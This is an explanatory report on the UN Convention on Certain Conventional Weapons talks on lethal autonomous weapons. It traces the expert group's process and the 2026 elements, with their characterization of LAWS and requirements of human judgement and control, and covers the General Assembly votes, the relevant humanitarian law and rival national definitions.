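# Definitions, human control and accountability in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

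## The UN talks and the law they start from

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. Since 2014, states have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss whether these weapons need their own rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They start from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict and already applies to every weapon used in it.

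### The convention and its expert group

The main text of the CCW is a framework with general clauses on membership and review, and all the restrictions on weapons are in separate protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The newest dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. Any party may propose a new one. A treaty on LAWS made inside the CCW would probably become the sixth protocol, and in 2022 eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted a text titled "Draft Protocol VI".

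The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the preparatory work. Its members are government delegations, and any party may send one. According to the UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), 73 parties took part that year. Singapore, which is not a party, attended as an observer. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a recognised role in developing IHL, also took part, as did campaign groups and universities. The group usually meets for ten days a year. It may discuss proposals, draft text and make recommendations, but only the parties can adopt a protocol. They meet annually and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years.

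The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) serves as the group's secretariat. Its staff in the CCW's Implementation Support Unit send delegations practical information for each session and publish the documents. They have no vote. The group's Chair, a diplomat whom the parties choose, is responsible for drafting.

Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes if no party formally objects. If a delegation objects to a draft, the Chair can either drop the draft or amend it until the objection is withdrawn. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state could stay out of one it disliked, but under consensus it can also stop everyone else from adopting it. The rule favours governments that are content with existing law, because that law stays as it was when talks fail. They lose little by objecting, while governments that want new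 rules get none. Løvold reports criticism of the practice as a *de facto* veto that tends to produce the lowest common denominator. Its defenders value it because any text that passes has the assent of the main military powers.

### From informal meetings to agreed elements

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online record of the talks, dates their start to 2013, when the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group first met in November 2017 and concluded that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems, including any future lethal autonomous weapons systems.

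The group drew up ten possible principles in 2018 and added another in 2019, and the parties endorsed the eleven guiding principles that November. The first is that IHL applies in full to these weapons. Three concern people: humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine; the interaction between human and machine should ensure lawful use; and states should operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command. Another three concern development and cover legal review, security against hacking and theft, and risk assessment during design and testing. Under the last four, states should consider how the technology might help them comply with IHL, should not describe the machines in human terms when they make policy, should not hamper peaceful research, and should regard the CCW as an appropriate forum. None of the eleven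 defines LAWS, sets a minimum of human control or prohibits a weapon, which helps explain why every party could accept them.

Because the group works by consensus, it failed to agree on a substantive report for 2020, and in 2021 it could not agree even on how to reflect its own discussions. Both times the Chair issued a summary instead, which commits nobody. The group did agree on a report in 2022, but only by saying little in it. The report affirmed that a state bears responsibility for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including those involving LAWS, and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. It also listed the options that delegations had proposed for what to do next, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures at all, without choosing among them. The 2023 report was more substantive, stating that states should limit the types of target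 an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operation, should train its operators, and must not deploy it if it cannot comply with international law.

Later in 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines. Delegations that disagreed about the form could therefore work on the same sentences and leave that question to the end.

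Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, introduced a "rolling text" at the second session of 2024, a single draft built from states' proposals that he revised after each round of comment. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six versions or partial revisions between November 2024 and September 2025, and UNODA lists more from December 2025 and June 2026. The work took 30 days of formal meetings, as well as many informal meetings. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, a day after the last revised draft was circulated.

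In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. In the machine-made transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says the elements contain a characterization (the CCW's word for a working description that states can revise) of LAWS, the application of IHL, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility. He called it "a monumental result". Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations, because a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared. These descriptions can both be true, since any delegation could have blocked the text.

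The elements are not binding. The group recommended that the Review Conference of November 2026 endorse them and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference extended the work, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### The votes in New York

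The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. Its resolutions on LAWS cannot create a treaty or instruct the CCW, but they put each government's vote on record. A draft goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all members, and then to the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
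| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 (resolution 78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 (resolution 79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 (resolution 80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have hardly changed, but the Assembly has asked for more over time. In the first resolution, it acknowledged "serious challenges and concerns" and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged the states that had voted for it to promote treaty negotiations. The second resolution opened an additional forum for discussion under UN auspices. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition for a treaty, reports that by 2025 the Assembly was calling on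 the CCW to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. The 2026 text calls on the CCW to "advance to negotiations".

The opposition has changed more than the totals suggest. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) reproduces the 2023 committee vote, in which Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no, while China, Iran, Israel and North Korea were among the abstainers. By December 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, North Korea had joined Belarus and Russia in voting no, and India had moved to abstaining, alongside China, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states. The United States was on neither list. In October 2026 it voted no, together with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, and nine states abstained. A yes vote is weaker evidence of a government's position than a no vote, because a government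 can vote for negotiations in New York without consequence and still dispute every word in Geneva.

### The rules of war that already apply

Most of the relevant IHL is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Some important military powers, including the United States, India and Israel, are not parties to it, but its core rules on attack still bind them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states.

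The law starts with the rule of distinction, under which attackers must at all times distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Protection from attack depends on conduct as well as identity. Civilians lose it while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A gunner may fire on a mortar crew in a schoolyard, but not on the school once the crew has left.

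An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the comparison depends on what the commander could reasonably expect before the attack, regardless of the outcome. Bombing one parked supply truck beside a crowded market would break the rule, even though the truck is a military objective.

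The duty of precautions in attack applies both before and after that judgement. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low. They must also give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm becomes excessive. A pilot on the way to bomb a bridge who sees refugees start to cross it must reconsider, and probably has to turn away.

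The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers any attack not directed at a specific military objective. It also covers the use of a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at such an objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as IHL requires. An army violates the ban if it fires a rocket that can miss by several kilometres at a barracks in the middle of a city, even if the crew is trying to hit the barracks. Digital Watch reports that the GGE applied the same idea to LAWS at its 2019 session, saying that states must not use a system that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use.

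Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires legal review of new weapons. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Before an army fields a munition that homes in on engine heat, for instance, its lawyers and engineers should establish whether the seeker can tell a tank from an ambulance in the places where troops will use it. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result. States outside the protocol dispute whether they have the same duty, though some, including the United States, conduct reviews anyway.

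Under the Martens clause, civilians and combatants in cases that treaties do not cover remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and Additional Protocol I and the preamble of the CCW repeat it. A soldier issued with a blinding laser in 1994, a year before the CCW protocol on such lasers, could not have taken the absence of a ban as permission to use it. Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. Some read it only as a reminder to states that custom still applies, while others think humanity and public conscience can make a weapon unlawful by themselves.

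All these duties fall on states, commanders and other people, because machines have no legal duties. Whoever holds a duty must be able to carry it out.

### The camps

The largest camp wants a binding treaty, and most of its members favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC supports the same structure. Austria, Mexico, Chile, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone are among the camp's most active members. Midway through the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In August it had counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's elements (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Both counts come from a group that campaigns for the treaty, and a government commits to less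 by backing a treaty in principle than by accepting a particular text as the basis for one.

A second camp accepts the need for common rules but leaves their legal form open, or gives it less weight than agreement among the military powers. In September 2026 the United Kingdom asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but did not specify a treaty. China asked for a mandate acceptable to all and supported continuing to develop rules within the convention. In a 2022 joint paper, France, Germany, the Netherlands and five other European states combined prohibitions with regulation without insisting on a treaty. Norway, one of those five, later changed its position and by October 2026 was calling for a strong negotiating mandate.

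Russia and the United States lead the states that consider existing IHL sufficient. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. According to Løvold, both governments prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no with them in October 2026, but that doesn't prove they share the same view of the law. Russia also wants the subject to stay in the CCW, where its objection can stop a text, and calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive.

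## What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the September 2026 elements characterizes LAWS. It determines which weapons are subject to the prohibitions and the human control requirement elsewhere in the elements, but does not itself ban or permit anything. A weapon outside paragraph 25 remains subject to IHL but to none of the elements' additional measures. Delegations spent most of 31 August, the first day of the final session, on this paragraph and were still arguing over single words the next morning.

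### The agreed wording

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the opening of the paragraph. It describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Of the three sub-paragraphs that follow, (a) covers the human decisions that take a weapon out of the category, (b) covers uses that kill nobody, and (c) leaves states free to revise the description.

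The phrase "operate together" determines which equipment counts as part of the weapon. The Chair's draft of November 2024 had "integrated combination". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, had "functionally integrated combination", and in June 2026 the wording became "functionally integrated technological components". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session, Mexico considered "functionally integrated" crucial because it showed that the parts need not be in one physical unit. Russia also wanted to cover systems whose sensors and command posts are separate from the launcher. Israel feared that the phrase would cover outside equipment. On 31 August the Chair, In den Bosch, replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he said "ultimately conveys the same meaning" in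 simpler language.

Sari doubts that. On his reading, functional integration limited the system to components that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. Equipment can "operate together" much more loosely. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a candidate target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Nobody could then list the weapon's parts in advance. Sensors and software that are able to supply data to an autonomous weapon, whether or not they do, might count as parts of it and might then need legal review as weapons.

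Israel interpreted the same change in the opposite way. It had considered the old phrase too broad, and on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, it welcomed the new one as a step towards precision. Since a lawyer and a government disagree about which phrase is wider, the old one probably had no settled meaning. Sari's concern is stronger for the network than for the weather station, which does not identify, select or engage anything. A shared radar helps to identify targets, and paragraph 25 contains no test for how closely it must be tied to the launcher.

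The words "capable of" replaced "can" and settled an argument over whether to define the weapons by their design. India and Israel had asked for "designed to", and China for "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Israel argued that weapons law normally defines weapons by their design, which shows their intended use. In den Bosch replied that the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun turned out to be an excellent anti-tank weapon. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove, and that most weapons are built to cause physical damage rather than specifically to kill. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons shows the risk of defining weapons by design. It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so it excludes white phosphorus shells made for smoke screens, even though they also burn people.

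On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch recorded the understandings that had guided its work. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement. Neither the purpose of a system's design nor its primary function counts, and the group had considered proposals to use such criteria but had not adopted them. This makes the category broad. China had objected that a device for marking targets might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone, and would then count as a LAWS. Under the Chair's reading, such a device could count if it also chose its targets by itself.

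To meet the definition in paragraph 25, a weapon must identify, select and engage a target. The paragraph doesn't define these verbs. Roughly, identifying a target means recognising that something matches what the weapon is looking for, selecting it means picking it out for attack, and engaging it means applying force. The December 2025 draft already listed all three functions together. Norway had wanted identification to be an alternative to the other functions, and called accepting it as a necessary condition a big concession. Each added condition narrows the category. South Africa wanted the stricter wording "positively identify". Norway replied that this would exclude weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, and that these are more worrying than the others.

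The last phrase concerns the person operating the system. It also depends on "capable of", so a weapon that can complete an attack without its supervisor is still in the category, even if the supervisor could stop the attack. As Chile pointed out, the paragraph does not require artificial intelligence. A simple sensor and a fixed rule could be enough.

### The dispute over "lethal"

International humanitarian law protects people from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian objects. Austria therefore objected that "lethal" is not a legal category, and Panama asked whether a weapon that severed a civilian's limb without killing him would fall outside the text. Russia answered that lethality is part of the group's mandate and so must be in the description. It proposed "causing death to a person", while the United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force".

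As a compromise, the December 2025 draft kept "lethal" in the name but added a sub-paragraph under which a LAWS still counts as one even if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. This did not satisfy the second group. On 31 August, In den Bosch put "with lethal force" into the opening sentence and told Panama that he needed the words to get consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. Several delegations replied that IHL has no definition of lethal force. Belgium feared the words would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Switzerland suggested "force" alone, and Russia suggested "lethal consequences".

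The final phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", is closest to Russia's suggestion. Taken alone, it would mean that nobody could classify a weapon until after it had been fired, as Norway had warned. The words "capable of" and sub-paragraph (b) avoid this. An autonomous munition that destroys an empty tank is still a LAWS, because it could have killed a crew. A radio jammer that can only break a drone's control link is probably not one. The paragraph gives no threshold between these two cases. A small interceptor that rams uncrewed drones is built to destroy machines, but its wreckage can kill someone on the ground, and governments could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to make it a LAWS.

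### Choosing a target or describing one

A person always takes some decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, even if only to switch it on. Sub-paragraph (a) addresses which of these decisions exclude a weapon from the category. In December 2025 it had one sentence, which kept a weapon in the category even if an operator had set the parameters of the target. By June 2026 it had a second sentence, which excludes a system when the people who plan, order or carry out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood the new sentence as intended to exclude "fire-and-forget" weapons, such as missiles that guide themselves after launch. Norway called the change a marked step back.

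The ICRC and Pakistan objected to how the text used the word "group". In the United Nations transcript of 31 August, the ICRC warned that a "group of targets" could mean tanks in general, so a commander could order a weapon to attack tanks, leave it to find them, and claim to have determined the target. Pakistan argued that soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics, so the second sentence would undo the first and "the characterization captures very little". Both could have accepted wording that made each member of the group specific. In den Bosch refused to write "group of specific targets", because the word "group" would then be superfluous, and kept "specific group of targets".

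The Chair's statement of 4 September gave the critics much of what they wanted. He said that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the system only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still falls within the characterization. Norway had offered a similar reading three days earlier, under which a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, but three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not, nor are "enemy vehicles". Türkiye was the only delegation to speak after the Chair, and it did not dispute the distinction. However, the explanation is in the record of the meeting rather than in the paragraph, and a government could contest it in later negotiations.

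Delegations also disagreed about whether the exclusion should depend on the timing of the engagement. Brazil pointed out that a weapon sent after one specific target might search for it for hours or days, while the situation its operators had assessed changed. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operators had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. In den Bosch suggested adding "and the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can know in advance exactly when a missile or torpedo will strike a moving target, and the United Kingdom proposed "circumstances" instead. The Chair's understandings of 4 September do not address this.

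Sub-paragraph (a) also fits poorly with the rule that a weapon's capability decides whether it is a LAWS, because who determined the target depends on the attack. The same munition could be a LAWS when a unit sends it to find any tank in a valley, but not the next day, when the unit sends it at one tank it has already found. An army that reviews or tests the munition before either attack would have to assume that it will be sent to find its own target.

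### Five cases

A frigate's crew identifies an enemy warship and fires a missile that homes in on it by radar. The missile steers itself, but it falls outside the characterization because the crew determined the specific target. It would probably still fall outside if the crew fired at a squadron they had identified and the missile selected one of the ships. It would fall within the characterization if the crew fired it into a stretch of sea to hit any warship it found there.

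A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles until it finds something to attack. If it homes in on the signals of any radar in an area, it is a LAWS if the strike can kill, because its operators set only the area and the class of targets, and the munition determines which radar to strike. Pakistan described a munition of this kind as the paradigm case. It is doubtful whether Brazil's variant counts. Its operators send the munition after one known radar, and it circles for a day. They determined the target, but by the time of the strike they may know little about what is beside it.

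A ship's close-in defence gun is a radar-guided cannon that shoots down missiles seconds before impact. The crew chooses only a class of targets. In automatic mode, the gun detects incoming objects and fires without waiting for the crew. Its shells can kill people, and its defensive purpose is irrelevant under the Chair's reading, so on the plain wording it is a LAWS. Czechia asked the group not to automatically cover air defences and vehicle protection systems, and Norway understood that some delegations wanted to exclude close-in guns. Norway saw no harm in including them, because they raise few concerns about human control. States could still exempt them later under sub-paragraph (c).

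Whoever lays an anti-vehicle landmine does not know which vehicle will set it off, or when. If "identify" and "select" cover any sensor that reacts to a set weight, the mine performs all three functions and is a LAWS. If they require some discrimination between objects, a simple pressure mine is not a LAWS, but a mine that uses sound and vibration to tell tanks from trucks may be one. Paragraph 25 does not settle which meaning is right. On 1 September China referred to weapons that a target sets off passively, in use since the First World War, as non-autonomous, and the United Kingdom did not want new wording to cover mines already in service. The opening sentence includes neither view.

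Software that recommends targets does not count as a lethal autonomous weapon if a person must approve each strike. For example, a program may analyse drone footage and propose a building to attack, but an officer intervenes by approving the strike before anything is fired. This holds even if he approves each proposal in a few seconds, because paragraph 25 sets no minimum standard for the intervention. AI targeting advice can therefore shape most of what an army attacks without any of the elements on LAWS applying to it, although the officer remains bound by IHL. The classification is less clear if the operators can switch off the approval step and let the system fire, because it is then already capable of attacking without them. It is also less clear if the software feeds data to an autonomous weapon, because it may then be one of the components "operating together". Australia said that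 the text was not meant to capture such decision-support systems, but the Chair's understandings of 4 September do not mention them.

### The rival definitions

The ICRC's own definition, set out in 2021, covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after a person has activated them. Such a weapon attacks when it senses a target profile, a set of characteristics such as shape or heat, and the user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The definition does not require a weapon to be lethal, and the ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A missile aimed at a chosen ship falls outside the definition. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) nevertheless called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

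The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to the encyclopedia article *Lethal autonomous weapon*, its definition covers any system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. The revision kept the core of this definition and still includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The directive excludes mines and treats missiles fired at targets chosen by an operator as semi-autonomous. It also does not require a weapon to be lethal, so its definition is in that respect wider than the one the US sought in Geneva.

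China's 2018 paper to the GGE listed five features of LAWS. The weapon is lethal, acts with no human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the definition excludes almost everything an army might want. Even a landmine, which arguably has the first four, is excluded because it does not learn. In 2022 China used these features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. "Acceptable" ones could be highly autonomous, provided that people could suspend them at any time and use them in line with IHL. A ban based on this distinction would place few limits on China.

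Russia has defined LAWS as fully autonomous unmanned equipment, other than ordnance, that carries out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. The exception for ordnance excludes missiles, mines and probably loitering munitions, and the requirement that no operator be involved excludes most systems with a crew.

The four definitions and the 2026 wording all exclude two of the five cases, the missile aimed at one ship and the advisory software. They differ on the other three.

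| Definition | Munition seeking any radar | Close-in gun on automatic | Landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 elements | Inside | Inside, on the plain wording | Unclear |
| ICRC, 2021 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| US directive | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| China, 2018 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Russia | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |

China and Russia thus joined consensus on a description much wider than their own. This committed them to less than it might seem, because the elements are not binding and sub-paragraph (c) lets any government reopen the question when a binding text is under negotiation.

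## Human control and foreseeable effects

A commander must judge whether the civilian harm she expects from an attack is excessive. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) argues that this judgement depends on values and how someone interprets the situation, rather than on numbers, so at least minimal human control over LAWS is indispensable. Almost every government in the Geneva talks accepts that people must keep some role, but they disagree about what that role must be, and much of the dispute has been about how to word it.

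### Four phrases

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal review, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. A state that accepts this phrase agrees that a person must understand and influence each attack, and that pressing a button whenever a computer recommends it is not enough. Article 36 (2016) later proposed some key elements of such control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and users need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the context. People must be able to judge and act in time, and someone must be accountable. The group acknowledged that these elements do not establish how much control is enough. It also suggested defining LAWS as weapons that operate without the necessary human control, which would have made every LAWS unacceptable by definition. The 2026 characterization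 instead describes what a weapon can do, so human control is a separate requirement for using it.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A state that accepts this wording must ensure that people make considered decisions about force, but they can do so when planning the mission or launching the weapon, and nobody has to supervise the weapon afterwards. The wording sets no minimum level of judgment, and each government decides what "appropriate" means.

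The rolling text joined the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS called this "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. A state that accepts this wording agrees that people must make the judgement and have some means of making the weapon follow it. How much control they need depends on the situation. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea may need little more than a crew that can switch it off, while a munition above a town needs more.

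In 2025, the Chair asked delegations whether indirect control, including control before the weapon selects a target, could be enough. Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that absolute control is not required, but found the question hard to answer without definitions of "direct" and "indirect". That September, delegations were still debating the meaning of the whole phrase, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

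At the start of September 2026 the Chair, In den Bosch, changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Human" applied to both nouns in the old phrase, but applies only to "judgement" in the new one. "Control" could then include a software boundary that stops a drone from leaving an area. According to the UN transcript of the debate, Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the text specified that humans exercise the control. Italy's description of the adopted elements a week later suggests that they kept this specification and added that control may be direct or indirect. A state that accepts the 2026 elements therefore agrees that people must exercise judgement and some form of control to comply with the law of armed conflict, but people may do so through limits they set before launch. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe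 also counts an earlier stage, technical design and programming, as one at which people can exercise control.

### Why governments object to "control" or to "judgement"

Israel supported the new order because the old phrase suggested continuous control over a weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the design of the system, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Singapore objected to an Irish proposal under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation, because incoming missiles leave an air defence crew only seconds, too little time to intervene meaningfully. This is a strong argument against requiring a human decision before each shot, but a weaker one against requiring supervision of the whole operation, because the same crew may have several minutes to switch the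 system off when an airliner approaches.

The United Kingdom argued that armed forces control their weapons through procedures and technical limits as well as through individuals. On this view, the legally important points are that a person makes the judgements the law requires and that measures of control put those judgements into effect.

The objection to "judgement" alone is that it can end before the attack starts. A commander may correctly decide at noon that a road carries only military traffic, but be unable to act when she learns at three that a school bus has turned onto it. New Zealand and the ICRC wanted compliance to cover action as well as the commander's determination. Bangladesh feared that "directly or indirectly" would reduce human involvement to something "merely remote or procedural". Panama also wanted to keep human control because it helps to establish who is legally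 responsible.

The ICRC's own position avoids part of this dispute. It told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A crew that allows its gun to fire only at fast objects in an empty sector of sea meets this standard without approving each shot. A commander's ability to meet it depends largely on what she can foresee.

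### The measures in the drafts

The December 2025 draft listed measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. States should operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. Those responsible for using a LAWS should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements help them do so by reducing the variety of situations the weapon can encounter.

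The draft also said that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. If a munition could enlarge its own search area, it could attack outside the area its commander had assessed. Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate a LAWS in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. Without such a mechanism, a commander who learns that a target is civilian may be unable to cancel the attack as IHL requires. Another measure, which was disputed separately, restricted LAWS to military objects.

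Under other measures, which applied throughout a weapon's life, states should test LAWS in realistic simulations, train their operators and reduce two kinds of bias. Data bias arises when the examples used to build a system do not represent what it will encounter. If most of the trucks in its training images are military, for instance, the system may classify farm trucks as military. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it.

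Delegations disagreed about whether these measures were obligations. The ICRC regarded all of them as a minimum. It pointed out that they set no maximum area or time, and that two of them required only that users "can" do certain things. Bangladesh warned that expressions such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options. Canada replied that the right measures depend on context, and that states do not have to apply all of them together.

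The following table compares the December draft with what delegations said about the September drafts and the adopted text.

| Measure in December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | In the 3 September revision; not among the losses that delegations named |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Deleted |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Apparently in the 3 September revision; not among the named losses |
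| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing from the Chair's text at the start of September |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system | Deleted |
| Timely deactivation | Not among the named losses |
| Testing and understanding | General requirement of understanding kept; France wanted more work on testing |
| Steps against bias | Kept, but Mexico wanted firmer provisions |

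The rule on mission parameters was dropped very late. The Chair was still refining its wording on 3 September, and Türkiye put its understanding of it on record on the afternoon of 4 September. The following week, Norway and France listed the rule among the missing elements. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice, so the remaining measures are probably more general than the December ones.

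Paragraph numbers changed between drafts. The requirement of human control was in paragraph 36 of the July draft and paragraph 35 of the 3 September revision. The measures were in paragraph 37 of that revision and paragraph 36 of the draft that Türkiye cited a day later.

### Predictability, reliability and related terms

The July 2026 draft also contained requirements for the technology itself. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the operation of LAWS. Governments often list these qualities together, but a weapon can have one without the others.

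Reliability is how consistently a system performs its function under stated conditions. A munition that recognises 99 of 100 tanks on a test range is reliable there. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what the system will do in a particular situation, including an untested one. A munition that always dives at the hottest object in view reliably follows a simple rule, but its user cannot predict what it will hit without knowing which object will be hottest.

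A system is understandable if its operator knows roughly how it works and where it fails, which depends on her training and on what the screen shows her. Explainability is narrower, and means that someone can give the reasons for a particular output, such as that the munition classified a vehicle as a tank because of its turret. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct an attack from records of the data, the software version and the human decisions. A flight recorder makes an attack easier to trace, but does not help the commander foresee its effects.

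A system can pass its tests and still behave unpredictably in the field, because a test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose engineers test a munition on clean tanks in dry, open country. In the field it may encounter tanks under nets, burning wrecks and farm machines of a kind absent from its training data. The enemy may also disguise vehicles or put out decoys. If the error rate in these conditions differs from the rate in testing, the commander has no reliable figure for it. More testing in varied environments, which the July draft required, reduces the problem but cannot cover every situation an army might meet. The system's behaviour may also change again if its software learns during use.

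### Effects that must be "anticipated and limited"

The December draft prohibited any attack with a LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the standard that IHL sets for the situation. This rule became paragraph 32 of the July draft. A separate prohibition covered inherently indiscriminate weapons, which are unlawful everywhere. The "anticipated and limited" rule applied to particular uses, so an army could lawfully use a munition in an empty desert but not over a city.

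The rule required a commander to be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. Anticipating them requires knowing enough about the weapon and the place to judge what it will strike and whom it may harm. Limiting them means keeping them within what the law permits. A commander who knows that a munition will attack every truck in a town, including civilian ones, can anticipate its effects but not limit them. If she confines it to a small wood without knowing who is sheltering there, she has limited the area but cannot anticipate the harm.

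The law does not require perfect foresight. Singapore pointed out that the legal standard is prospective, and Canada suggested the wording "effects that can be reasonably anticipated". The words "as required by IHL" tied the rule to existing duties. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe derived a similar requirement from the duty of precaution, arguing that users can adjust or cancel a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably foresee them.

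The final version does not include the prohibition in this form. Brazil said at the preparatory meeting a week after adoption that the text fell short of recognising the existing prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, according to the UN transcript. The ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies, as Panama told the same meeting, but the elements no longer specify what that ban means for a weapon that chooses its own targets. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in November the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a prohibition of systems whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

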